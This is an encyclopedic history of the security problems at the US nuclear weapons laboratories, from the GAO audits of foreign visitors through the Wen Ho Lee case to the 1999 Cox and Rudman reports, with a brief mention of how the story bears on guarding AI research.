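# Security crackdowns at US national laboratories and their effects on science

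## The weapons laboratories and their security before 1999

In 1999, allegations that China had stolen American nuclear weapon designs, together with the case against Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, led the US government to impose new security rules on the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons. Scientists warned that the rules would drive away talent and foreign collaborators. Defenders of the rules answered that the laboratories had ignored warnings for twenty years. The government introduced lie detector tests, placed new limits on foreign scientists and reorganized the bureaucracy, and people have argued ever since about how much these measures harmed science and whether they improved security. The debate is now relevant to AI as well, because governments want companies that develop advanced AI to guard their work against foreign theft, and the laboratories have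 decades of experience with such demands.

### What the laboratories do and who runs them

Three US national laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb program, built Los Alamos, in New Mexico, as a closed town in 1943. Despite strict secrecy there, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Sandia, in Albuquerque, followed in 1949 and Lawrence Livermore, in California, in 1952. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, while Sandia engineers the rest of the weapon, such as the arming and firing systems. In the late 1990s, each laboratory employed between 6,000 and 8,000 people.

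The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories but pays contractors to run them. In the 1990s the University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore, and Lockheed Martin ran Sandia. A weapon designer at Los Alamos was therefore a university employee, and DOE had to work through orders and contract terms to change how he handled documents. In *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the FBI's view that the contractors had gained so much autonomy that authority was separated from responsibility. The FBI also thought that the laboratories' own security staff had to divide their loyalties between cutting-edge research and protecting secrets.

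Classified work made up only about 25 to 30 percent of research and development at the weapons laboratories, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Working Group on Foreign Visits and Assignments* (1999). The rest ranged from biomedicine and climate to astrophysics and car engines. Some of this was diversification after the Cold War, but the laboratories' legal mandate was already mixed. GAO's *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988) explains that in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the government to keep weapons information secret and also to cooperate with other countries on peaceful nuclear energy.

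Weapons work relied on open science, and more heavily after nuclear testing stopped. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in 1992. After that, designers had to use computer codes that model how materials flow and compress in an explosion to predict whether an aging warhead would still work. They needed the fastest computers available and people who were good at fluid dynamics, materials and lasers, all fields with large unclassified literatures. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel of outside advisers to the president, noted in its *Findings* (1999) that simulation had replaced detonation as the best way to test a new weapon, which made the laboratories' computing a major target for foreign theft.

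Recruitment linked open research to weapons work. Postdoctoral fellows, researchers on short appointments after the doctorate, were the laboratories' main source of new permanent scientists, but researchers that good could also go to universities or companies. Open research gave fellows results to publish and well-known colleagues to work with, whether or not they went on to careers in weapons. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board argued that international collaboration helped DOE attract and keep top scientists, and that severe restrictions would put it at a disadvantage in competing with those employers. The board was not neutral, since it advised the head of the department whose laboratories were being criticized, but PFIAB, which harshly criticized DOE's security, agreed on this point. PFIAB wrote that some foreign scientists at the laboratories had made such unusual contributions that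 they were nearly irreplaceable.

### Secrets, near-secrets and fences

By law, only people who need classified information and hold a security clearance may see it. The government grants clearances after a background investigation. At DOE, seeing weapon designs required a "Q" clearance.

Sensitive unclassified information is a much looser category of material that is not classified but whose spread officials want to limit. In the 1990s it included companies' proprietary data, export-controlled technology and some nuclear information, but it had no precise boundaries.

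A foreign national is a person who is not a US citizen, so the rules for foreign visitors did not apply to naturalized Americans such as Wen Ho Lee. DOE also kept a list of sensitive countries, whose citizens got extra checks for reasons of national security, nuclear proliferation, regional instability or support for terrorism. The 1997 list had 25 entries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India, Israel and Taiwan. The list changed with politics, and thirteen countries, including South Korea, South Africa and Brazil, had come off it in 1994.

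Each laboratory was divided into areas with different levels of security. Anyone could walk into the open areas, which held cafeterias, visitor centers and museums. Controlled areas, where most foreign visitors worked, required a badge and held valuable equipment and sensitive unclassified information, but no classified work. Classified research took place inside security areas, behind fences and armed guards. According to GAO, 5 to 10 percent of foreign visitors ever entered a security area, usually for a short time and always with an escort. When an uncleared visitor did enter, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, everyone in the area had to stop classified work until the visitor left, even behind closed office doors. The board agreed with the principle of protecting each area according to its own risk, regardless of what else was on the site.

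### The auditors' findings

In a 1988 review, GAO concluded that the system for screening foreign visitors worked much less well than its designers supposed. The review covered visits to the three laboratories between January 1986 and September 1987, when about 6,700 foreign nationals came, some 900 of them from communist or other sensitive countries. The auditors examined the files of 181 visitors from communist countries. DOE's own rules required a background check, a search of intelligence and FBI files, on 176 of them. DOE never requested one for 119 of them, and for another 51 the results arrived during or after the visit. Three suspected foreign agents got in. In a sample of 818 visits, DOE had flagged one as involving a sensitive subject, and the auditors found at least 37 more.

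DOE officials generally accepted the facts and said they were improving their procedures. What happened next was that the number of visitors climbed and the rules got looser. GAO's *DOE Security* (1996) put the average at nearly 6,000 foreign visitors a year from January 1993 to June 1996, 55 percent above the level of 1986 and 1987. The Cold War was over, and DOE wanted the exchange. Its headquarters handed the laboratories more power to approve visits themselves. In 1994 it also excused Los Alamos and Sandia from requesting checks on visitors from sensitive countries unless they were going to enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. Checks had been slow enough that some visits had fallen through. Livermore never asked for the exemption, which produced something close to a natural comparison for the years 1994 to 1996:

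| Laboratory | Visits from sensitive countries | Background checks | Share checked | Chinese visitors checked | Russian visitors checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 2,714 | 139 | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Sandia | 1,156 | 53 | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| Livermore | 1,602 | 700 | 44% | 39% | 46% |

GAO compiled these figures for its 1997 review. It also documented 13 cases in which people with suspected links to foreign intelligence entered without a check, eight at Los Alamos and five at Sandia, the two exempted laboratories.

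DOE rarely turned visitors away because of a bad background check. Instead, it would shorten the visit, restrict the buildings or topics, or assign a closer escort, so a missing check deprived the laboratory of a warning but seldom changed who came. About 4 percent of the checks that DOE did obtain turned up something derogatory. DOE accepted all of GAO's recommendations but objected that GAO overrated the checks, because foreign intelligence services increasingly relied on scientists and business people with clean records instead of intelligence officers. In 1990, a DOE task force had concluded that security would suffer little if the checks stopped altogether. GAO replied that it was only asking DOE to follow its own order, and conceded that it could not confirm that any of the 13 visits had compromised US security.

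The auditors also objected to the subjects of some visits, and here the laboratories had a better defense. DOE required its approval for any visit that involved a "sensitive subject," and the three laboratories reported 72 such visits between January 1994 and July 1996. GAO reviewed 167 others and found numerous cases that appeared to involve sensitive subjects. Sixteen visits and assignments to Livermore, for example, concerned inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers squeeze a pellet of fuel until it fuses. DOE listed the field as sensitive because the physics bears on weapons. Laboratory managers pointed out that researchers all over the world, including Livermore's own, published on it, and said that DOE's criteria were too broad and out of date to apply. DOE's export control officials answered that sensitivity depends on the visitor's country. A published technique may be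 harmless in one country's hands but exactly what another lacks, and the host scientist has no way to know which. Both arguments seem right, and together they explain why the definition of a sensitive subject was never settled. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board said that DOE should classify any project dangerous enough to need protection beyond the existing export rules, since another ill-defined list would only confuse people.

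Some of the security lapses were basic. Laboratory staff left six boxes marked "sensitive material" in a hallway open to foreign visitors. A department mailed a newsletter containing classified information to 24 uncleared people, 11 of them foreign visitors. During one exercise, a security team without badges carried off a complete computer system while talking loudly about what to take next, and the employee who saw them did not ask who they were. When one scientist learned that certain visitors could not stay after hours, he or she moved them and the research off site. Los Alamos let foreign visitors work unescorted at night in controlled areas because, as one official put it, the laboratory wanted to keep a "campus atmosphere."

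The three laboratories also had few staff for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and blocking foreign spies. Their combined counterintelligence budget was $905,000 in fiscal year 1996. Los Alamos had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time counterintelligence staff and Livermore had 5.5, although Los Alamos received nearly twice as many visitors from sensitive countries. Each laboratory paid for the program out of its own overhead, and DOE headquarters could not compel any of them to act on its advice.

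None of this proves that visitors stole anything. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board heard of no known case of espionage by a foreign visitor, and observed that the people who had compromised secrets in the past were employees with clearances. But counterintelligence officials briefed GAO on recent cases of possible theft or compromise in which foreign nationals at the laboratories "played a prominent role." The board may have meant proven cases and the officials suspected ones. Outsiders cannot tell, because the details stayed classified and the CIA and FBI refused GAO's requests for data. The audits do establish that DOE broke its own rules for a decade and would have had trouble detecting a theft.

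### Twenty years of warnings

Foreign visitors were one of many security concerns at the laboratories. In 1999 PFIAB, whose harsh criticism of DOE helped shape that year's reforms, published a *Chronology of Security Analysis Reports of DOE, 1980-1999* with about 110 entries under headings such as personnel security, information security and counterintelligence. The oldest entry concerns GAO's September 1979 finding that Los Alamos had mistakenly declassified sensitive weapon design information, which had turned up in a library open to the public. In 1990 auditors at Livermore could not locate 12,000 secret documents, and more than 10,000 were still missing the following January. DOE's inspector general repeatedly found people holding Q clearances they did not need, including 1,058 in a single 1991 review of contractors under the Albuquerque office. According to Government Executive's *Scathing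 report details neglect at DOE labs* (1999), GAO alone had issued 32 reports with nearly 50 recommendations in 19 years.

The total somewhat overstates the evidence of security problems, because several reports appear under two or more headings, many entries are routine annual reviews, and dozens are described only as "classified findings." Frequent audits of nuclear weapons work also raise the total. These factors do less to explain why the same findings recur. In 1986, DOE inspectors at a weapons laboratory reported that any authorized user could remove the classification from a file and move it from the secure part of the computer system to the open part without detection. PFIAB's *Management and Planning* (1999) cites this warning and also reports that DOE's spending on safeguards and security fell by roughly a third in a decade.

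In late 1996 the deputy energy secretary, Charles Curtis, ordered threat assessments and new guidance on sensitive subjects, but the initiatives lapsed after he left office. Congress added $5 million for counterintelligence in fiscal year 1997, but some facilities promptly cut their own spending on it. When the GAO findings reached the press in autumn 1997, Energy Secretary Federico Peña announced tighter measures but insisted that there was "no immediate danger at any of our sites," according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reacts to Questions over Nuclear Security* (1997).

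In July 1997 DOE officials briefed the national security adviser on suspected Chinese espionage. He asked an interagency board on counterintelligence to review the department. In September the board made 25 recommendations and noted that DOE had carried out few of those it had already received. The officials who drafted the response wanted the president to sign it because they doubted that DOE's staff would listen to their own secretary. President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 (PDD-61) on February 11, 1998. The full text is secret, but PFIAB's *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61* gives its main provisions. Clinton ordered DOE to set up an independent counterintelligence office under a senior FBI executive with direct access to the energy secretary. The laboratory directors became personally answerable for counterintelligence at their sites, and DOE was to write performance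 measures into the contracts to address the weakness the FBI had described. He also ordered a new headquarters office for foreign visits, both to guard against foreign visitors and to help qualified foreign scientists take part.

Carrying it out took more than a year. The FBI executive started work in April 1998 and delivered his study on July 1, the day after Peña resigned. Bill Richardson became secretary in August and sent the White House an action plan in November. Meanwhile, according to PFIAB's *Assessments*, officials fought over whether the program should cover all DOE laboratories or only the weapons ones, and over how widely to use lie detector tests. Some declined to help because they thought the scheme would not work. GAO's *Problems in DOE's Foreign Visitor Program Persist* (1998), testimony to Congress that October, reported that the failings of 1988 essentially remained, and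 cautioned DOE against letting the laboratories approve foreign visits before fixing those failings. The final plan contained 46 actions, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Status of the U.S. Department of Energy's Counterintelligence Implementation Plan* (1999). DOE issued it to the laboratories on March 4, 1999, the week the espionage allegations reached the front pages.

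## The Wen Ho Lee case, 1995 to 2006

The allegations that reached the front pages in March 1999 were nearly four years old. In the spring of 1995, American scientists who followed China's nuclear program began to suspect that its rapid progress with small warheads came from espionage. That summer a stranger approached the CIA outside China and handed over Chinese papers, including a secret 74-page plan from 1988 for modernizing the country's nuclear forces. A two-page chart in the plan listed facts about American warheads, among them the W88, the newest and one of the most compact, which the Navy carries on submarine missiles. *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Specter 2000), by Arlen Specter, the Republican senator whose subcommittee investigated the case, describes the contents of this "walk-in" document and treats it as central to the affair.

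The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the stranger. It is still unclear why China would reveal a theft. *China* (2006), a Congressional Research Service chronology, lists several possible explanations: China may have wanted to make its deterrent more credible or to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or it may have blundered. DOE reviewed the document again after the CIA's warning and still found genuine American secrets in it.

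Notra Trulock, who headed DOE's intelligence office, gathered veteran weapon designers from the three laboratories and government intelligence analysts to assess how much China had learned. In September 1995 they agreed on nine bullet points that filled less than two pages. They concluded that China had obtained some classified data, which had helped its designers see what was achievable and avoid dead ends, but that it might have made its advances on its own. This account comes from *The Predicate*, a chapter of the review that Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, completed for Attorney General Janet Reno in May 2000.

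Trulock's office never gave the FBI the bullet points. When it briefed the bureau in October 1995, with no weapon designer in the room, it described a much bigger loss. Censors deleted the exact words before the Justice Department published the chapter, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), Specter's final account, explains the difference. If China had based its new warheads on a stolen W88 design, the FBI needed to find one person who had passed a large package from one place, whereas scattered facts could have leaked at different times from many people. The FBI looked for one person and so, Bellows wrote, spent years "investigating the wrong crime."

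In April 1999, the intelligence agencies' damage assessment concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its weapons program. The agencies could not tell whether China had any blueprints, and they attributed some of its progress to open publications and its own research. Some weapons veterans doubted that spying had mattered much. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with China's weapon designers, argued that they had made their important advances without it. A House committee under Christopher Cox took a far more alarming view that May, and its report helped drive the new security rules.

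### How the inquiry settled on Lee

DOE began its own inquiry in September 1995 with one investigator and an FBI agent on loan. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, another chapter of the Bellows review, describes their work in detail. They planned to identify people who had worked with information on the W88 warhead and check those names against records of travel to China and of Chinese visitors. At Los Alamos they listed seventy employees who had been to China, then narrowed the list to those who also had W88 access. Including their work at Livermore, they spent about four weeks reviewing files and conducted three interviews.

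Investigators ruled out other possible sources for reasons that had little to do with evidence. A Livermore scientist misunderstood a question and answered March 1990, two years after the date on the Chinese document, so the investigator ruled out the entire laboratory. The search for W88 papers there had covered only one of many vaults. The investigators listed Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on their slides but never went there. They also did not examine Sandia, where engineers had turned the design into a usable weapon.

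Neither DOE nor the FBI examined the Navy and the contractors. DOE's investigator, who had no authority outside the department, left them out. The FBI depended on DOE to tell it where else the data had gone, but DOE never supplied a list. To avoid alerting a suspect, the investigators also kept interviews to a minimum, and so avoided the scientists who could have told them how far W88 information had spread. Robert Vrooman, then head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, later said that a detailed description of the warhead had gone to 548 recipients in the government, the military and defense companies. In September 1996 a weapons expert told the FBI that the Navy and its contractors would have had the plans. Agents wrote this down but did not follow it up.

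In March 1996 the FBI agent on loan to DOE drafted a plan for a wider investigation, with leads at Livermore, Sandia, Pantex, the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and two DOE offices. DOE's intelligence office removed those leads from the report before sending it to the FBI on May 28. It also dropped a third suspect without any new evidence. The final text named Wen Ho Lee and his wife, Sylvia, as "the most logical suspects," and two days later the FBI opened a full investigation of only the couple.

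Lee, a native of Taiwan, earned a doctorate in Texas, became a US citizen in 1974 and joined Los Alamos in 1978, where he worked on simulation codes in X Division, the weapon design group. He had given the FBI reasons to investigate him. In December 1982 an FBI wiretap recorded him telephoning a former Livermore scientist whom the bureau suspected of passing secrets to China. Lee told the man he thought he could find out who had "squealed" on him. Lee denied making the call until agents told him of the recording. He then helped the bureau with its case, and in 1984 he took a polygraph test that satisfied it. In a 2001 book, Lee wrote that he had called because the other scientist, also from Taiwan, had lost his job over trips there and to China, and Lee wanted to avoid the same trouble.

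In 1994, a leading Chinese weapons scientist visiting Los Alamos greeted Lee and let the others present know that Lee had helped China's weapons work. Lee had never reported knowing him, although the rules required it. The FBI opened a preliminary inquiry but suspended it in November 1995 to make way for DOE's. Bellows thought this record justified a full investigation of Lee, but he objected that Lee had become the only suspect when others with the same access had also traveled to China.

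### An investigation that nobody pushed

The FBI then did very little. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, which summarizes the Bellows review, reports that the case was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence work for much of the investigation. Headquarters sent two extra agents specifically for the case, but Albuquerque gave them other work.

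The most damaging omission concerned Lee's computer. In 1993 a monitoring program at Los Alamos flagged his unusually large file transfers, but it flagged about 180 users a week, and nobody passed the warning to counterintelligence staff. In April 1995 Lee signed a waiver that let the laboratory audit his computer use. The official who searched the records for the FBI missed the waiver, and the bureau still believed it needed a court order. Bellows concluded that agents could have searched Lee's files at any point from 1994 on.

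In 1997 the FBI asked the Justice Department to seek electronic surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs wiretaps on suspected foreign agents. Department lawyers refused, and Reno later defended them, saying the FBI had not ruled out other people with the same access. Specter and Bellows both thought the refusal was wrong. But Bellows added that the application repeated DOE's misstatement of what China had obtained, so the Justice Department could not have submitted it to a court if it had known the truth.

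In August 1997 Louis Freeh, the FBI director, told DOE that it should not leave Lee in place for the sake of the investigation. DOE left him there for another sixteen months, with access to a vault of 50,000 classified documents. According to CRS, critics cited press reports that Lee had been chosen in spring 1997 to lead an update of the weapon codes and had hired a Chinese citizen to help. Even on the government's theory of the case, leaving him in place was very bad security. The FBI feared alerting Lee, but it had no wiretap or monitoring of his computer that might have caught him in the act.

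### Polygraph tests, a newspaper story and a dismissal

DOE lost patience in December 1998, with the Cox committee about to finish its work, and had Wackenhut, a security contractor, question Lee under polygraph. The session took place on December 23, the day he returned from a family visit to Taiwan. The Senate Judiciary Committee suspected that the department was mainly protecting its image. Lee revealed during the session that, while he was on an approved trip to China in 1988, two weapons scientists had come to his hotel room and asked about detonation points in a warhead. He said he had told them that he did not know and did not want to discuss it, and that he had left the visit out of his trip report because he was afraid of getting into trouble.

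The Wackenhut examiners told Lee that he had passed. DOE later changed the result to "incomplete," and the FBI studied the charts and said he had failed. The FBI gave him its own test on February 10, 1999, and told him he had failed it. Specter and Bellows both concluded that Wackenhut had misread its charts. But CRS also cites a press account that the first test showed a high degree of truthfulness, and prosecutors conceded in court in December 1999 that Lee had passed it. The three conflicting official results from the same charts cast doubt on the polygraph's reliability, whichever was right.

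Because of the disputed pass, the FBI's Albuquerque office wrote to headquarters in January 1999 questioning whether Lee was the prime suspect, and the bureau nearly closed the investigation. Between mid-January and February 17, Lee deleted large numbers of files. He later told investigators that the portable tapes they were looking for had been in his office on the day of the Wackenhut test.

On January 7 the Wall Street Journal reported the loss of W88 information, with little effect. In March the New York Times published "Breach at Los Alamos," in which unnamed officials said that China had used stolen secrets to make a leap in miniaturizing its bombs and that the White House had played the matter down. Gary Samore, who had handled the case at the National Security Council, denied that the White House had done so. The article did not name Lee.

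On March 5 Lee let agents search his office. Vrooman, who listened to that day's interview from another room, said he and the agents came away convinced that Lee was not a spy. Two days later the FBI interrogated Lee again, this time without a lawyer present. Agents told him he had failed the December test, threatened him with arrest, referred to electrocution and demanded that he sign a confession. The Attorney General's Review Team called these threats inappropriate and reported that the Albuquerque office had wanted to leave Lee "in despair."

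On March 8, two days after the Times story, Los Alamos fired Lee for violating security rules, and the Associated Press published his name. Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, told the Times that Lee had "stonewalled" his questioners. On March 17, nine days after the firing, Freeh reminded the public that the FBI had charged nobody and that "nobody should be accused of anything."

### The tapes

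The search of Lee's office unexpectedly revealed that in 1993 and 1994 he had gathered weapon files on the classified Los Alamos network into 19 bundles, moved them to the laboratory's open network and copied 17 of the bundles to nine portable tapes. In 1997 he made a tenth tape with current design codes. The files totaled more than 800 megabytes, or about 400,000 pages, and seven of the ten tapes were missing.

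According to an opening statement at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing after the plea, the files included codes that simulate a thermonuclear explosion, the exact dimensions and materials of modern weapons, and data from past nuclear work. Anyone with Lee's password could have reached his files on the open network over the Internet. His daughter testified that she had logged in to the laboratory's computers from her university in Los Angeles to play a game.

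Lee said he was making backups. The laboratory had changed its operating system before, and he feared losing his work in another change or a crash. He pointed out that he had protected the files with three levels of passwords, given them obvious names and listed them in a notebook labeled "How to Download Files." Others at Los Alamos said that moving files between the two networks was common. Lee admitted that making the tapes outside the secure area and leaving files on the open system broke the rules.

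His lawyers also pointed out that when Lee copied the files, they were labeled "Protect As Restricted Data," a marking below Secret that the laboratory used for large volumes of changing scientific data. The government classified them as Secret or Confidential only after his dismissal. This weakened the wording of the indictment more than the substance of the complaint, because a file of warhead dimensions can be dangerous even if nobody has reviewed its label.

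### Indictment, jail and plea

On December 10, 1999, a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data. Some counts alleged that he intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and these carried a maximum sentence of life in prison. The FBI had conducted over 1,000 interviews and searched more than a million computer files without finding evidence that he had passed secrets to China or anyone else, and prosecutors did not charge him with espionage. Hours before the indictment, his lawyer had offered another polygraph test and "credible and verifiable" information on what had happened to the tapes.

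At the bail hearing, Stephen Younger, who directed nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands the codes could "change the global strategic balance." The US attorney warned that hostile intelligence services might abduct Lee and take him abroad. Judge James Parker ordered Lee held without bail. Lee was kept in solitary confinement without outdoor exercise, and was shackled for a significant part of the time.

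The government's case weakened over the following summer. The defense asked which country Lee had meant to help, and in July prosecutors named eight governments, including those of China, Australia, France and Switzerland. They alleged that in 1993, when he feared being laid off, he had looked into jobs in all of these places except China. Taking his work along to impress a foreign employer may be a serious security risk, but it is a different crime from the spying for China that the public had been reading about. Lee also denied the job-hunting theory.

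In August John Richter, a senior weapons expert, testified that 99 percent of the information was publicly available, and that foreign governments could not build sophisticated American warheads from the codes. He considered the data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests the real "crown jewels". Richter was not neutral, since he said he wanted Lee acquitted, but Younger was an official of a laboratory under attack for losing secrets. At the same hearing Robert Messemer, the lead FBI agent, admitted that he had wrongly testified in December that Lee had lied to a colleague. He called the error an honest mistake.

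Parker granted bail on August 24 and wrote a week later that the files no longer seemed so clearly to deserve the government's description of them as crown jewels. An appeals court blocked the release on September 1. The two sides, which had been negotiating for weeks, then announced a plea agreement. It stalled for three days when Lee disclosed that he had copied some or all of the tapes. On September 13, 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, and prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts.

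Parker then apologized to Lee from the bench. He said Lee had been "terribly wronged" by his detention in "demeaning, unnecessarily punitive conditions," and that the executive branch had led the court astray. President Clinton, whose administration had brought the case, said he found it difficult to reconcile the warnings about Lee with the sudden agreement to free him.

The officials responsible conceded little. Norman Bay, the US attorney, said the case concerned a man who had mishandled huge amounts of nuclear data "and got caught doing it." Reno and Freeh argued that learning what had happened to the tapes mattered more than a trial, and the plea required Lee to answer questions. He said he had thrown the tapes away in January 1999. FBI agents dug through a public landfill in New Mexico late in 2000 and reportedly found none of them.

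Lee's defenders often compared him with John Deutch, a former CIA director who had kept Top Secret files on home computers connected to the Internet. Unlike Lee, Deutch was never held in solitary confinement. The Justice Department at first declined to prosecute him, and Clinton pardoned him in January 2001. Others thought the comparison unfair to Deutch, arguing that the two men had different intentions.

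### What the reviews established

Specter and Bellows both found that Lee had put highly sensitive data at risk for years while he was under suspicion, and that DOE and the FBI had missed repeated chances to stop him. The Senate Judiciary Committee also said that Lee had repeatedly lied to investigators, and that the government had lost the credibility to insist on its own version of events. The committee defended the claim that the files were extremely sensitive, but noted that prosecutors who called Lee too dangerous to speak to visitors had left him free from March to December 1999 without seeking to monitor his communications. It questioned whether the harsh conditions in jail were meant to force a confession.

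Bellows and Specter's committee differed over who had misdirected the search. Bellows blamed DOE's intelligence office for misleading the FBI, and the FBI for believing it. Specter's committee thought the bureau was using DOE's report as an excuse, since any competent agent would have treated it as a starting point. The two accounts are compatible, but Bellows's is more detailed because his team had some 50,000 pages of internal records and conducted about 170 interviews. Senator Charles Grassley dissented from Specter's first report, calling the evidence against Lee weak. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2001) described the Bellows review as a lesson in how not to conduct a counterintelligence investigation. In *Statement of Assistant Director John E. Collingwood*, the FBI replied that its persistence had led to the indictment.

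The public record supports a serious case of mishandling, which Lee admitted in part, but it does not show that he committed espionage. Nobody has publicly traced the W88 information to him or shown that anyone else received the tapes, though nobody can rule that out because the tapes are missing. The files he copied were a separate matter from the W88 leak, which the FBI had quietly begun reinvestigating by September 1999. That November it reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organizations that turn a warhead design into a finished weapon, possibly Sandia, Lockheed Martin or the Navy. The first inquiry had skipped these organizations.

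### Did ethnicity drive the choice of suspect?

The claim that Lee was ethnically profiled came largely from people inside the investigation. Vrooman said in August 1999 that Lee's ethnicity was "a major factor" and that investigators had ignored white colleagues with the same background. He said DOE's short list left out 15 people who had done nuclear weapons research and visited China. One white specialist in Lee's field who had worked on classified material and visited China professionally was not on the list. Charles Washington, a former acting head of counterintelligence at DOE, also said that Lee was singled out because of his ethnicity. Vrooman had a grievance, since he went public after Richardson had recommended disciplining him for his part in the case, but it is harder to explain Washington's support that way.

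In June 1995 a DOE investigator proposed in writing, as an "initial consideration," identifying US citizens of Chinese heritage who had worked on the design. He called this a logical starting point because American intelligence agencies believed that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese.

Bellows found no evidence of racial bias. He wrote that the investigators never carried out the June proposal and that they collected names based on access to the W88, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors, without filtering the files by ethnicity. Lee's name had come up repeatedly because of the 1982 telephone call and the FBI's open inquiry. Of the twenty Livermore employees listed in DOE's report, nine had been born in the United States. Trulock made a similar defense in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Official Denies Bias in Los Alamos Spy Case* (1999), saying that nine of the 12 people on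 the short list were white. Specter's committee also rejected the profiling charge. In a separate review, Senators Fred Thompson and Joseph Lieberman found that investigators considered the Lees' ethnicity only after Wen Ho Lee had become the chief suspect.

*Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke 2001, Associated Press) reported that Bellows's finding contradicted what other government officials had said. Lee's supporters dismissed the finding, and one of them, Cecilia Chang, argued in Fox News' *Supporters of Wen Ho Lee Blast Federal Report* that a review by a federal prosecutor "cannot be objective." Bellows's harsh criticism of his own department and the FBI is evidence against that claim. A better objection is that he answered a narrow question, showing only that nobody had sorted the files by race. A scientist born in Taiwan was more likely than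 his colleagues to know other Chinese-speaking scientists, travel to the region and host its visitors, so apparently neutral criteria would count against him more. Investigators who believed that China recruited ethnic Chinese also had a reason to find the same contact more suspicious in Lee than in a white physicist. Paul Moore, who had led the FBI's counterintelligence work against China, defended that belief. James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, replied that it did not make Chinese Americans suspect as a group.

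On August 25, 2000, Parker ordered the government to give him internal documents bearing on selective prosecution by September 15, so that he could decide whether the defense should see them. Lee entered his plea two days before the deadline and both sides withdrew their motions, so the court never ruled on whether the prosecution was selective. By then, Asian American groups were already urging scientists to boycott the laboratories.

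In December 1999, Lee sued the Energy and Justice departments and the FBI under the Privacy Act for leaking information about him to the press. His lawyers tried to make reporters identify their sources, and judges held several reporters in contempt for refusing. The suit ended in June 2006 with a settlement of about $1.6 million. The government paid $895,000 toward his legal costs and taxes without admitting wrongdoing. Five news organizations that Lee had not sued paid the remaining $750,000: the Associated Press, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the Washington Post and ABC News.

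## The security measures of 1999 and 2000

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson and Congress wrote most of the new security rules in the nine months between Lee's dismissal in March 1999 and his indictment that December, while investigators still did not know where the W88 information had leaked from. They often worked against each other, and both based their arguments on two reports released in May and June.

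### The Cox and Rudman reports

Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, chaired a House select committee on American security and commercial dealings with China. His committee charged in May that inadequate security at DOE had allowed China to acquire classified information on seven types of American nuclear warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, an article named after the second of the two reports. Some senators put it more strongly at a joint hearing of four committees on June 22, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (2000). Frank Murkowski, who presided, took the Cox report to mean that China had stolen design information on virtually all of the most advanced American weapons. Jim Bunning called the laboratories "a fast food take-out window for nuclear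 secrets."

The evidence supported less than that. The "walk-in" document of 1995 also covered seven warheads. The panel that produced the second report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), read this document and wrote that it described the warheads' technical characteristics in varying detail. Some of this information was still highly sensitive, but it had been widely available for more than a decade inside the laboratories, the Defense Department and private contractors. The panel rejected both the view that China had nearly duplicated the W88 and the view that it had learned very little, and endorsed the intelligence agencies' April assessment. It complained that in the public debate "possible damage has been minted as probable disaster," but credited Cox's committee with getting the public's attention.

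Clinton had asked for this second review on March 18, ten days after Los Alamos fired Lee (Clinton, 1999, *Statement Announcing a Review of Security at the Department of Energy*). Warren Rudman, a former senator who chaired PFIAB, led a panel of four. The others were a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, and Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised DOE and the CIA. In 90 days they interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited the three weapons laboratories and two weapons plants.

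The panel called DOE's record on secrecy the worst it had encountered and blamed it largely on a lack of accountability. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, the answer was "It depends." Sandia had answered to nine DOE security organizations. DOE had taken 45 months to fix a doorknob that was stuck open and gave access to sensitive areas. The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait until its sponsor left, as they had with Charles Curtis's 1996 initiatives. The panel concluded that DOE could not reform itself, even under an energetic secretary.

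It therefore recommended that Congress move weapons work into a new agency, either semi-autonomous within DOE or fully independent like NASA, but not in the Defense Department. Its model for security was the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. Managers there built security into each program at the planning stage, and security officials had a vote in decisions. The office had about 250 contract officers handling more than 1,000 contracts, while DOE had some 1,300 employees in its Albuquerque field office alone.

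The panel called the previous twenty years "a controlled experiment of a sort," in which agencies such as NASA had combined good science with respectable security and DOE had not. This comparison is loose, because NASA did not run nuclear design laboratories and nobody had audited it for lost warhead secrets. The panel's better evidence was the long list of faults that DOE had known about and not fixed. The panel was cautious about espionage, concluding that the record supported plausible inferences about what had leaked and how, but no proof, and that the true damage might never be known.

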